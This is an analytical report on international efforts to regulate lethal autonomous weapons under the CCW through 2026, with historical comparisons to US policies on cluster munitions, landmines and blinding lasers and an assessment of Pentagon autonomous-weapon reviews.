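The CCW is a short framework treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A protocol binds only the states that accept it. The convention's 128 parties normally meet once a year and hold a larger review conference about every five years. They can refer a subject to a group of governmental experts, mostly diplomats and officials speaking for their governments. The parties have not restricted a new kind of weapon since the 1990s, although in 2003 they adopted a protocol on clearing explosives left over from war.

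Both the group and the parties decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no state formally objects. If 127 parties wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people and one objected, the 127 would have to drop the ban or find wording that the last state could read as something less than a ban.

In the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of a session in March, a Pakistani diplomat said the group sat until one or two in the morning in 2023. It asked delegates whether they could live with each passage and "ended up deleting almost everything from the report", the diplomat said. Belgium's delegate warned at the same session that the group could cut most of its report again.

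The consensus rule also has the advantage that any text adopted has the acceptance of the United States, Russia, China and India, so none of them can easily dismiss it as law made by others. A treaty that a majority wrote without them would not have that acceptance.

### Informal talks and 11 principles

In 2013 the parties asked their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons. The experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The 2016 review conference then created the formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017.

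The United States suggested in its *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2014) that the talks focus partly on weapons reviews and produce a set of best practices, perhaps in time for the 2016 conference. States would have shared advice on how to examine a new weapon, but each would still have reached its own conclusion. Many governments wanted more. Acheson (2017), in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*, reported from the GGE's first session that most states already saw a legally binding instrument as the best option.

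In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles, which the parties endorsed. Under these principles, IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons, people remain responsible for decisions to use them, and states must ensure accountability through a responsible chain of human command. Principle (e), on weapons reviews, repeats most of Article 36 but begins "in accordance with States' obligations under international law". This wording did not require states that have joined Additional Protocol I, or the United States, which has not, to change what they do. States that have joined can read it as a reminder of their duty, while the United States' *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020) calls such reviews "a good practice".

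Human Rights Watch (2019) had criticised an earlier version with ten principles for mentioning "potential policy measures" without containing any. That is true, but the principles did give later drafters some agreed wording that would be embarrassing to reopen.

### The text of September 2026

A US State Department spokesman told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time" to negotiate a binding instrument because states still disagreed about which weapons they were discussing and what the problem was. The objection was reasonable, since the CCW group had not agreed on how to describe an autonomous weapon.

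That November the parties partly met it by asking the group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty or a political declaration, so governments that disagreed about whether it should be legally binding could still work on the same text. This was the group's first three-year mandate, and the parties wanted the work finished early if possible, preferably before the end of 2025, as the group's Dutch chair explained in the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*.

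The group needed the whole period, and spent 30 days in formal meetings on a "rolling text" that the chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round. Some states declared in *CCW/MSP/2025/WP.5* (2025) that the text was already a sufficient basis for fulfilling the mandate. On the last day, 4 September 2026, Le Poidevin of Reuters reported that American and Russian opposition had made three diplomats doubt that the group would agree, but the group adopted the report by consensus that day.

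*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, gives the most detailed account of the agreed elements. The group describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a weapon combined with technological components that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention. This description excludes weapons when the person planning or carrying out the attack decides the specific target and the timing.

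This description is close to the American definition, but the two may differ in borderline cases. Under Directive 3000.09, a missile that picks one ship from a flotilla chosen by an officer is semi-autonomous. Its status under the Geneva wording is less clear, because the officer chose a group of ships and let the missile pick one. When the group adopted the description, the chair read out an interpretation of it, which Colombia and Ireland later treated as part of the result.

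The elements also list measures for complying with IHL. States should use these weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, and be able to stop or disable the weapon where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and against operators trusting the machine too readily.

Other passages were dropped. The UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, records many regrets about the omissions. Brazil regretted the omission of requirements that weapons be reliable and predictable and that their use be traceable, which had appeared in every earlier version. Ireland regretted the omission of the role of ethical perspectives and the legal review of weapons after modification. Norway wanted a rule that a person must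 authorise any material change to the mission or the target settings. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded major changes at the last minute.

The elements do little to settle the four legal questions discussed earlier. They do not require a person to decide on each attack. They call for limits on duration and area but give no figures, so they do not establish how long a judgment made before launch remains valid. They rule out holding the machine responsible but do not specify whether responsibility falls on the commander, the operator or the manufacturer. They leave out ethics, so they do not address the claim that the principle of humanity forbids machines to kill people.

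### Meaningful human control

Campaigners have used "meaningful human control" since about 2013 to describe what they think the law should require. Supervision by a second machine would not meet this standard, nor would supervision by a person whose control is only nominal. The ICRC and many governments also use the phrase, usually to mean that people understand the weapon, limit its targets and the area and duration of its use, and can intervene.

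The difficulty is deciding how much control is enough. If one operator supervises 20 drones, and each attacks a vehicle about once every five minutes, the operator has an average of 15 seconds to examine each attack and decide whether to stop it. A supporter of strict rules would probably call this control in name only. A commander might reply that the real control came earlier, when officers restricted the drones to an area with no civilian traffic.

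The United States prefers the term human judgment, which it uses in Directive 3000.09. The chair's drafts combined judgment with control in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The final text refers to "control and human judgment", and Italy's delegate understood that people exercise both "directly or indirectly". That wording probably allows both the supervised drones and the commander's reply. Nobody won the argument, but Russia, which had long resisted new rules, accepted a text that makes control necessary for compliance with the law.

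### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Most supporters of new rules favour a two-tier approach. The first tier would prohibit some autonomous weapons outright, and the second would restrict the rest, for example to certain targets or areas.

Governments disagree about which weapons belong in the first tier, the weapons to be banned. A narrow version would ban only weapons that cannot comply with IHL. Those weapons are already unlawful, so the ban would add clarity and some pressure but no new prohibition. The ICRC wants the ban to cover any autonomous weapon that targets people, and any whose behaviour its users cannot sufficiently predict. That would forbid some weapons that a national reviewer might otherwise approve.

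Delegates disagreed about whether the September text has two tiers. France and Spain said that it does. Cuba said that the text had lost this approach, and Brazil said that the language on prohibitions was weaker than before. France could point to a structure of prohibitions and regulations, but Brazil wanted the prohibitions to name weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate or limit, and the text no longer names them.

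### What governments want, and whether national reviews are enough

The **United States** submitted a working paper on 4 November favouring a non-binding document. The US argued that states could update such a document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal restrictions. It would rely on weapons reviews and a clearer account of existing IHL. But it has not treated current review practice as complete, since in September its delegate listed "when and how modifications of the systems should be reviewed" among the subjects that needed more time.

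**Russia** told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. It accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose its form. Russia did not discuss reviews at length there, but it in effect treats national procedures as enough, since they are the only check left if there are no new rules and each state chooses its own form of control.

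Israel stressed that the September report does not settle the nature of any future instrument. Israel praised weapons reviews in 2016, and so comes closest to saying openly that such reviews are enough.

India wanted the group to keep deliberating and have enough time to do so, to avoid stigmatising new technology, and to let states compare how they apply the agreed elements at home. This would improve national practice while leaving the decision with each state. India did not claim that reviews alone are adequate.

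**China**'s position is less clear. In September it said it supports the continuous development of rules within the convention, which implies that national reviews are not enough. But in a 2022 working paper, it classed autonomous weapons as "unacceptable" only if they had a demanding set of features, including being impossible to stop once started and able to learn beyond what people expect. A government could support a ban on that category and give up very little, for the reason given earlier for the British definition.

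The positions of **Britain, France and Germany** are disputed. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, lists all three among countries that resisted a binding law in November. Yet France had told the September meeting that the next mandate "could be a mandate for negotiations of a future instrument". Both accounts can be true if France was willing to negotiate a document without deciding beforehand that it would be binding. France also wanted more work on testing and on reviewing modified weapons, so it regards reviews as necessary but incomplete. Germany wanted a "meaningful instrument" and Britain wanted a mandate with broad support, and neither said that reviews were enough.

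Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that want a binding protocol. They object to relying on national reviews because they expect reviewers in different countries to reach different answers. Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that could undermine the law. In September Brazil spoke for 47 states that wanted negotiations, and Algeria made a similar call on behalf of the African parties. By the middle of the November conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign had counted 98 supporting states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though Jurist explains that the figure includes states merely open to the idea.

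The ICRC, which attends as an observer and cannot block decisions, considers reviews essential but no substitute for common limits. In September it called the agreed text a "missed opportunity" because it mostly restated general rules instead of guiding those who build and use the weapons. Its delegate also tried to discourage states from giving the group the same mandate again, listing about a dozen synonyms for "finished".

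### Votes in New York

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so a few opponents cannot block a resolution. Its resolutions on this subject are recommendations and create no treaty obligations. The table shows the votes in its First Committee, where all UN members consider disarmament drafts before they go to the full Assembly.

| Year | What the draft did | For | Against | Abstained | States voting against |
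|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | Arranged consultations in New York | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | Urged completion of the elements, with a view to negotiations | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | Called on CCW parties to move to negotiating an instrument | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

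The full Assembly adopted the first three drafts as resolutions 78/241, 79/62 and 80/57. Support has hardly changed, but the later drafts asked for more, and the United States, which voted in favour in 2023 and 2024, has since voted against. In October 2026 the five opponents cast under 3% of the votes, and China abstained. All of the opponents except North Korea belong to the CCW, so any one of those four could block the same proposal in Geneva three weeks later.

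### The review conference of November 2026

The conference opened on 16 November and was due to end on the 20th, but delegates continued through the night and finished just before five on Saturday morning. Deen (2026) reported in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations on an agreement, asked delegates in a video message to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

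Governments arrived with very different timetables. The table draws on the account of the working papers and the adopted final document, CCW/CONF.VII/11, in 日本時事新聞.

| | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Austria and six others | New protocol | Draft for the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
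| Proposal in a conference paper | New protocol | Draft for the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | Instrument whose nature remains open | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

The parties endorsed the September elements and told the group to "elaborate" an instrument from them by consensus. They did not use the word "negotiate". The group is to consider how existing IHL applies, what measures would help states carry it out, and whether states need to codify or develop the law further. Its report must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The next session begins on 1 March 2027.

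Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had stalled from the first day, while American delegates had sought a text everyone could accept. Jurist reported that Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The final document records that the parties failed to adopt even an agenda or rules of procedure, but does not name the states responsible. The United States also disclosed that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week, so the two governments may be discussing part of the subject outside Geneva.

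### Progress or another postponement?

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). There are good reasons to agree. The group previously had to list the elements of a document and now has to write it. The United States, which had wanted until 2029 for a first version, accepted a report in 2028. Governments that opposed new law agreed that the group should at least ask whether the law needs developing and should give an answer on legal form.

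Critics see this as another delay. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International said that states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that the parties had not agreed to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The group will have 20 days over two years, compared with 30 over the last three. In 2028 it will need consensus to recommend a protocol, and the parties will need consensus to adopt one, so a state that objected in November can object again at either stage.

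The November decision is a conditional deferral, and a more complete one than the Air Force's in 2009. It would let the 128 parties, acting together, adopt a binding protocol if there is a consensus recommendation to do so. It also sets a date, but only for the group's report, and the parties could receive that report in 2028 and postpone again. There is no interim rule beyond existing law, so nobody has to pause the development or use of autonomous weapons while the group writes.

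The critics have the stronger argument on the legal questions. States have agreed on what to discuss and usefully improved the wording of what they had already accepted, but they have not given up any weapon or any disputed reading of the law. The Swiss view would look stronger if the 2028 text required a new review after a weapon is modified or ruled out weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict. The review requirement seems attainable, since both France and the United States have asked for more work on it.

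### A treaty outside the CCW

States that don't want to wait for consensus at the CCW have other options. The General Assembly could launch negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on that treaty and on the one banning cluster munitions, told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. Panama has pointed to Article 8 of the CCW, under which a majority of the parties can call a conference on a new protocol. Talks could then start without consensus, though the conference might still need consensus to adopt anything.

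A treaty among willing states could ban autonomous weapons that target people, set a common definition of "attack", specify when a software update requires a new review, and make it a crime to use a weapon outside its tested conditions. It could also bar members from selling the banned weapons or letting allies station them on their territory. Weapons reviewers in different member states would then apply the same rules.

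A treaty could not bind the United States, Russia or Israel without their consent, and their weapons are among those that matter most. It would not easily become customary law for them either, because a state that objects persistently while a custom is forming is generally not bound by it. Singapore, which also hopes for binding rules, told the September meeting that an instrument without the states that have significant capabilities "would then hardly be considered effective". South Korea and India warned against splitting the work between forums, and so did South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate.

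Membership would not make compliance easy to check either. An inspector can count missiles, but two drones that look identical may differ only in whether their software waits for an operator to select the target, and engineers can change that in an afternoon. Compliance with a protocol inside the CCW would be just as hard to check.

The new mandate may also delay work on a treaty without the major powers. A government that would prefer to include them has a reason to wait for the 2028 report before committing money and goodwill.

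## What happened when earlier weapons were restricted until a condition was met?

The United States has tied limits on other weapons to dates and conditions, and it dropped two of those limits before they took effect. In 2008 the Pentagon promised to stop using unreliable cluster munitions after 2018, but it dropped the promise 13 months before the deadline. President Clinton committed to joining the landmine ban treaty by 2006 if the military found alternatives, but his successor abandoned the plan in 2004. The United States became stricter on blinding lasers, which Army lawyers approved in 1988 and the country helped to ban seven years later.

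### Cluster munitions and the 1% rule

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions. Submunitions that fail to explode can kill people who pick them up years later. The older American types had dud rates between 2% and 14%, according to Military Times' *US Army wants to manufacture 30000 155mm cluster shells per year* (2025). One of them, the M26 rocket, carries 644 submunitions, so it would leave about 90 duds at a 14% dud rate and about six at 1%.

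Defense Secretary Robert Gates approved the 1% standard in June 2008. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2024) describes it as an "unwaiverable" requirement for any cluster munition that US forces used after 2018. Until then, a combatant commander, one of the senior officers who run American operations, had to approve each use of a less reliable type. Gates signed the policy 20 days after other governments had agreed on a treaty banning cluster munitions. The United States did not join those talks, and American officials preferred to make the weapons more reliable.

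This deferral was far more complete than the Air Force's in 2009 because it set a dud-rate limit, a deadline and a default. If the services did nothing, they would lose the use of their old munitions on 1 January 2019. The weak point was verification of the dud rate, which each service would do for itself, including after use in the field, according to an official question-and-answer sheet in a leaked diplomatic cable published in Scoop's *Cablegate*.

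Verifying a dud rate below 1% requires testing hundreds of submunitions. If testers fire 300 without a dud, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is that low, but only for the ground and weather they tested in. Mud, trees and old fuzes produce more duds.

The policy changed some weapons. In December 2008 the Army decided to stop buying a cluster warhead for its guided rockets because up to 5% of the submunitions failed, and it later bought an alternative. Artillery shells were harder to bring into compliance. *Cluster Munition Replacement Technologies (CMRT) S&T Concepts*, a 2016 report from ARDEC, the Army's armaments research centre, said that the stockpiled shells did not comply and that self-destruct fuzes had not brought their failure rate below 1%. The Army held most of the country's cluster munitions, so the deadline would have removed a large part of the stockpile from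 use.

On 30 November 2017 Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan replaced the cluster munitions policy. Commanders could approve the use of the old munitions in extreme situations, with no end date. The services would retire them only once they had enough replacements to meet commanders' requirements. New purchases still had to meet the 1% standard or have "advanced features" that reduced the danger from duds. The Pentagon argued that it could not "risk mission failure" by giving up the best weapons it had, according to a Reuters report carried in APA's *U.S. military to indefinitely delay ban on cluster bombs*.

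Shanahan also blamed several years of budgets that "under-invested in replacement systems". That explanation is reasonable, but it is a weak excuse because the department set the condition itself and then did not find the money to meet it. Congress shares the blame because it approves the budgets. The word "unwaiverable" had kept officials from granting exceptions, but a later deputy secretary could still sign a different policy.

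Ryan Boone, an analyst quoted in the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' *Pentagon Eases Restrictions on Cluster Munitions*, defended the change as a stopgap that kept most of the 2008 aims and avoided a "self-imposed capability gap". Because the stopgap had no deadline, the worry was that it would last. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2022) asked whether the Pentagon and its suppliers would treat replacements as less urgent.

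Boone was partly right, though the replacement came slowly. Basmaci and Chappell report in *Recommit to Restraint in U.S. Cluster Munitions Policy* that in September 2025 the Pentagon gave Tomer, an Israeli state-owned company, a contract worth up to $829.1 million for a new cluster shell, the XM1208. The Army has also looked for American factories that could make 30,000 a year. Military contractors put the shell's dud rate below 1% in tests, but Chappell, quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *New US cluster bombs pose ‘severe, foreseeable dangers’*, objects that tests often take place in ideal conditions or on a computer. When Israel fired an earlier generation of American cluster munitions into Lebanon in 2006, about 40% of the submunitions failed, according to the UN.

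The new XM1208 shell carries nine submunitions, compared with 72 in the older M864. If both had a 14% dud rate, 100 new shells would leave about 126 duds and 100 old ones about 1,008. The XM1208 would therefore probably be an improvement per shell even if the contractors' figure is too optimistic. But an army that fires many more of them could lose much of that benefit.

Meanwhile, the United States sent the old munitions to Ukraine. Since 2010 Congress has forbidden exports of cluster munitions with a dud rate above 1%, so the standard remained in law for exports after the Pentagon relaxed it for its own forces. President Biden waived the export limit at least seven times. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a plan to move almost 50,000 more American-made cluster munitions from Turkey to Ukraine, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor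 2026* (2026). The same summary mentions reports, which its researchers could not verify, that Israel, the United States or both had used cluster munitions in Iran. Apart from one reported strike in Yemen in 2009, the last confirmed American use in a war was in Iraq in 2003. American forces had therefore largely stopped using these weapons years before the deadline, and they did not immediately return to them after the 2017 change.

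### Landmines under five presidents

The Ottawa treaty of 1997 bans antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or comes near them. President Bill Clinton did not sign it, mainly because of the mines defending South Korea. In a 1998 directive, he committed the United States to joining by 2006 if the Pentagon identified and fielded suitable alternatives to its antipersonnel mines and to systems that mix them with anti-tank mines.

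This condition was looser than the 1% rule because it set no numerical threshold for "suitable", and the Pentagon would in practice decide what counted. The default was also weaker, since the United States would stay outside the treaty and keep its mines if nobody found an alternative by 2006.

The Army's Spider system, an alternative to mines, signals a soldier when somebody approaches, and the soldier decides whether to fire. Early designs also had a switch that let the munition fire when its victim triggered it, which would have made it a mine under the treaty. The Army eventually left the switch out.

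By then the deadline no longer applied, because in 2004 President George W. Bush had abandoned the goal of joining. Every president since has changed the limits.

| Year | President | Policy on antipersonnel mines |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Clinton | Join the treaty by 2006 if suitable alternatives exist |
| 2004 | Bush | No plan to join; only self-destructing mines after 2010 |
| 2014 | Obama | No use outside the Korean peninsula |
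| 2020 | Trump | Self-destructing mines anywhere, in exceptional circumstances |
| 2022 | Biden | No use outside the Korean peninsula |
| 2025 | Trump | Self-destructing mines anywhere, in exceptional circumstances |

In 2020 the White House justified the change by arguing that Obama's restrictions could put American forces at a "severe disadvantage". When asked what counted as an exceptional circumstance, a defence official replied that "war is exceptional". If any war counts as exceptional, the condition excludes almost no use of mines, because armies seldom need to lay them in peacetime.

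Biden restored the Korean exception on 21 June 2022 (Kimball and Gordaneer, 2022, *Biden Reverts to Obama-Era Landmines Policy*). His policy also restricted transfers, yet in 2024 his administration agreed to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine and approved a second batch 12 days later, according to the Stimson Center. The administration changed its position because of the war but left the written limit unchanged.

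On 2 December 2025, the Department of War (2025) issued a memorandum replacing Biden's limits with the current interim policy, which took effect at once. Combatant commanders may authorise mines in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances", with no express geographic limit, and must notify the Secretary as soon as practicable afterwards. Pete Hegseth ordered a review to recommend a permanent policy within 90 days, by 2 March 2026. He also told the reviewers what he expected in that policy, including no geographic limits, which left them little to decide on that point. No permanent policy appears to have become public by early December, and the interim policy remains in force until Hegseth signs one.

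The new limits may already have been tested in combat. Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) cites images of American anti-vehicle mines near Iranian villages in March. The mines came from a system that can also scatter antipersonnel mines, but the letter does not establish that it did so there. Human Rights Watch also asks in the letter what the current American policy is.

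Through every policy change since 2004, the United States has continued to promise not to use persistent mines, which stay live indefinitely. Under the interim policy, every mine must destroy itself within 30 days and have a backup that deactivates it if self-destruction fails. This limit was relatively easy to keep because the Army already had self-destructing mines when Bush adopted it, whereas the promise to give up all antipersonnel mines depended on a replacement that commanders did not yet have.

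### Blinding lasers

Soldiers use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. A beam strong enough to damage a gunsight can also destroy the eye behind it, and by the 1980s several armies were working on lasers that might be aimed at people.

In September 1988 the office of the Army's judge advocate general reviewed the use of lasers as antipersonnel weapons, mainly under the rule against unnecessary suffering. The reviewers compared blindness with the other injuries a soldier might suffer in battle, including death, and found that these lasers were lawful. Their argument has some force, since it seems strange to let an army kill a soldier but not blind one. Opponents replied that shell fragments blind a few of the people they hit, while a blinding laser would deliberately and permanently blind nearly everyone it hit.

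Lawyers had already concluded that blinding laser weapons were lawful, so the weapons were not put on hold until a legal condition was met. The remaining objections were political and moral. Sweden pressed for a ban, the ICRC brought together eye specialists, lawyers and soldiers to study the injuries, and Human Rights Watch publicised American laser programmes in 1995. That year a Chinese company was offering a portable laser that could injure eyes. American commanders then had to consider that their own pilots and gunners could be victims of a fairly cheap weapon.

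On 1 September 1995 Defense Secretary William Perry prohibited the use of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness and supported negotiations on a ban. The CCW parties adopted the ban, Protocol IV, on 13 October. The Army cancelled a rifle-mounted laser the same month. It had said the weapon was for attacking enemy optics, but critics feared that soldiers would use it against eyes.

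Protocol IV succeeded partly because it is narrow. It bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to permanently blind the naked eye, or an eye behind ordinary glasses, and forbids governments to transfer them. It does not ban rangefinders or bomb-guidance lasers, and it does not cover blindness that is a side effect of a legitimate use, such as attacking optical equipment. The United States could therefore accept the ban and keep almost all of its lasers.

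The consensus rule does not explain why the talks on blinding lasers succeeded, because the same conference in Vienna also tried to strengthen the CCW's rules on landmines and failed. The parties had to resume the landmine talks in 1996. Armies had stockpiled millions of mines and built defences around them, but hardly any relied on blinding lasers.

### Why one limit lasted and the others did not

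| | Cluster munitions | Landmines | Blinding lasers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | No more than 1% duds | Suitable alternatives | None; already found lawful |
| Decider | The services and the Pentagon's leaders | The Pentagon and the President | The Defense Secretary, then CCW parties |
| Deadline | End of 2018 | 2006 | None, but a conference was due |
| Substitute | For rockets, but not yet for most shells | Operator-controlled systems, still in development | Lasers for other purposes |
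| Investment already made | Very large | Large | Small |
| Outcome | Deadline dropped in 2017 | Goal dropped in 2004 | Ban still in force |

The deadlines did not hold, but they had some use. Shanahan had to sign a new policy and give reasons, which journalists and Congress could criticise. The Air Force, by contrast, faced no deadline for answering the legal questions, so it did not have to explain what had become of them when it replaced its 2009 plan.

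Having a substitute seems to have mattered more. This fits the differences within the cases as well as between them. The Army gave up its cluster rocket warhead but kept its cluster shells, and it gave up persistent mines but kept self-destructing ones. Both times, it gave up the weapon it could more easily replace. This is suggestive but not proof, because officials may also work harder to replace weapons they already want to abandon.

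A limit is harder to undo when an outside body sets it. A deputy secretary cannot cancel Protocol IV on blinding lasers, which the United States joined in 2009. But the United States accepted the protocol when it had little to give up, and it stayed out of the treaties on mines and cluster munitions, which would have required it to give up far more. The protocol may therefore have preserved a decision that was easy to make in 1995 without being the reason for it. States can also leave treaties, as Lithuania did with the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025.

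A military that has trained its units to use a weapon and stockpiled it will want a replacement before giving it up. Blinding lasers had not reached that stage in 1995, which made it an unusually good time to ban them.

### Three cases do not give a success rate

These cases were chosen because they are well documented and involve the same institutions, not at random, so they don't show that one restriction in three lasts in general. There may be no public record of weapons that officials quietly dropped after a lawyer's warning, or of conditions that everyone forgot.

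Even if these three cases were a random sample, one success in three would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The cases also influenced one another. Frustration with the CCW's mine talks led to the Ottawa treaty, which became a model for the ban on cluster munitions.

How to score these cases is debatable. The cluster policy could count as a failure because Shanahan dropped the deadline, or as a partial success because the Army stopped buying one warhead and eventually ordered a shell meant to meet the standard. The ban on blinding lasers succeeded, but it isn't a success for conditional deferral, because nobody had made their use wait until a legal question was answered.

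### Autonomy is harder to single out

Engineers can measure a cluster shell's dud rate, and a laser's power and wavelength help show what it was designed to do. Autonomy, however, depends on a weapon's software and how a force uses it, so a government has no stockpile of it to destroy, as it would with blinding lasers.

The Air Force's 2009 condition was closer to Clinton's "suitable" alternatives than to the 1% rule, because somebody had to decide what would satisfy it. More money might have produced a reliable shell by 2018, but money cannot settle whether a commander's judgment before launch is still valid six hours later.

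A weapon whose operator selects the targets is an obvious substitute for an autonomous one. Drones with a good radio link can already be operated this way, and giving up autonomy might make little difference to them. The substitute works badly against missile salvos and under radio jamming, where armed forces most want autonomy, so a promise to wait is likely to come under the same pressure there as the cluster munitions deadline did.

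Protocol IV suggests a narrower approach of banning a technology for one purpose but otherwise allowing it. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people roughly follows this approach, and would still allow the guns that defend ships against missiles. But it would be harder to verify than the laser ban because compliance would depend on the weapon's software.

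## Has postponement held autonomy back in practice?

There appears to be no public case of a legal condition stopping an American autonomous weapon. The Pentagon's senior review went unused until at least 2022, and officials have since declined to discuss it. Meanwhile, the department has asked for tens of billions of dollars for autonomous warfare and announced a command to lead it.

Until 2022 the review seems to have been a condition only on paper. Since late 2025, militaries appear to have been making growing commitments that are hard to reverse. There is less evidence of a constraint on actual weapons, but much of that evidence would be in design papers the public cannot see.

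### How many weapons have gone through senior review?

Pentagon officials used to answer this question. The statements in the table come from DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* (2022), Human Rights Watch and the Congressional Research Service.

| Date | Speaker | Statement |
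|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Pentagon spokesperson | No weapon had needed a senior review |
| 2022 | Michael Horowitz, then head of the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office | No part of the department had yet triggered a full review |
| 30 January 2023 | Defence official briefing campaigners | Could not comment on individual weapons |
| August 2023 | Senior Pentagon expert on autonomy | The department had "started that process", but the details were not unclassified |
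| September 2023 | Pentagon spokesperson | Could not comment on any particular weapon |
| March 2026 | Congressional Research Service | Senior officials had not confirmed whether the country was developing lethal autonomous weapons |

Horowitz's answer is strong evidence for the inoperative reading, because officials cannot refuse a weapon that nobody submits for review. He was praising the directive in the same speech, so he had good reason to mention any refusal. The review had existed for about ten years by then.

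Officials may have kept refusals secret since 2023, but they could just as easily have kept approvals secret. Secrecy does not explain the earlier period, when officials said plainly that there had been no reviews. Their later silence does not show that reviews have begun, since the official who briefed campaigners in January 2023 would not even confirm what Horowitz had said publicly the year before. The remark from August 2023 suggests more strongly that reviews had begun, but it might only have meant that the new working group was answering programme managers' questions, as Horowitz had described earlier that summer.

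The Pentagon does not seem to have published a count of waivers. Breaking Defense pointed out that the 2019 statement would still be true if a weapon had received a waiver, because a waiver removes the need for a review. Congress should now hear about every new waiver. But Basumallik and colleagues warn that the yearly reports might omit older waivers, and that the Pentagon could let a waiver run past its expected end without telling Congress again.

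### Did the services mistake the directive for a ban?

A condition can hold weapons back even if officials never apply it, because people may avoid proposing weapons that would trigger it. One version of this argument is that the services misread the directive as a ban and so did not propose autonomous weapons.

Some senior people certainly misread it, including the general mentioned earlier, who was in charge of modernising the Army in 2021. CSIS called the review "incredibly rigorous", and the old text did not explain how to start one. A programme manager who expected a long review with an uncertain result might well have chosen a design in which an operator selects the targets.

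But nobody seems to have publicly named a weapon that a service dropped for this reason. A simpler explanation is that experimental programmes do not yet need approval under the directive, and Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that even the most advanced programmes were still experimental. Its examples were the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly with piloted fighters, and the Navy's Sea Hunter and Overlord uncrewed ships.

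The claim therefore gives the constraint reading only weak support. If it is true, a misunderstanding of the policy held weapons back, rather than an open legal question, and a clear explanation should have removed the obstacle. The 2023 revision was meant to provide one. A surge of proposals afterwards would support the claim, but the Pentagon stopped commenting on reviews at about the same time.

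### LRASM and ATLAS

The dispute over the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) shows how much can depend on how a weapon is classified. The New York Times reported in 2014 that, in a test off California the previous year, a bomber's crew guided an early version of the missile for the first part of its flight. The missile then cut its link to the crew and chose which of three ships to hit.

The Pentagon classified LRASM as semi-autonomous because people choose its targets. Critics such as the physicist Mark Gubrud replied that a missile that searches for an enemy fleet by itself is autonomous. Under the directive, the classification depends on whether the crew selected particular ships or only an area to search. How the missile picks a ship is secret, and an observer watching the test could not have told which the crew had done.

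The Air Force declared LRASM ready for its B-1 bombers in December 2018. Three months later the Pentagon said that no weapon had needed the senior review, so the missile must have entered service without it. This modestly favours the inoperative reading, because officials could keep a very capable missile out of the review by classifying it in a way that nobody outside could check. But they may have classified it correctly, in which case the condition did not cover LRASM and the missile is not evidence that the condition failed.

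ATLAS, the Army's Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System, is weaker evidence. In February 2019 the Army invited companies to help build software that would let armoured vehicles find, identify and engage targets at least three times as fast as crews could by hand. News reports compared the planned system to AI-powered killing machines. The Army then reworded the invitation to say that Directive 3000.09 still applied and that the programme did not change policy. Officials said that a soldier would still decide whether to fire.

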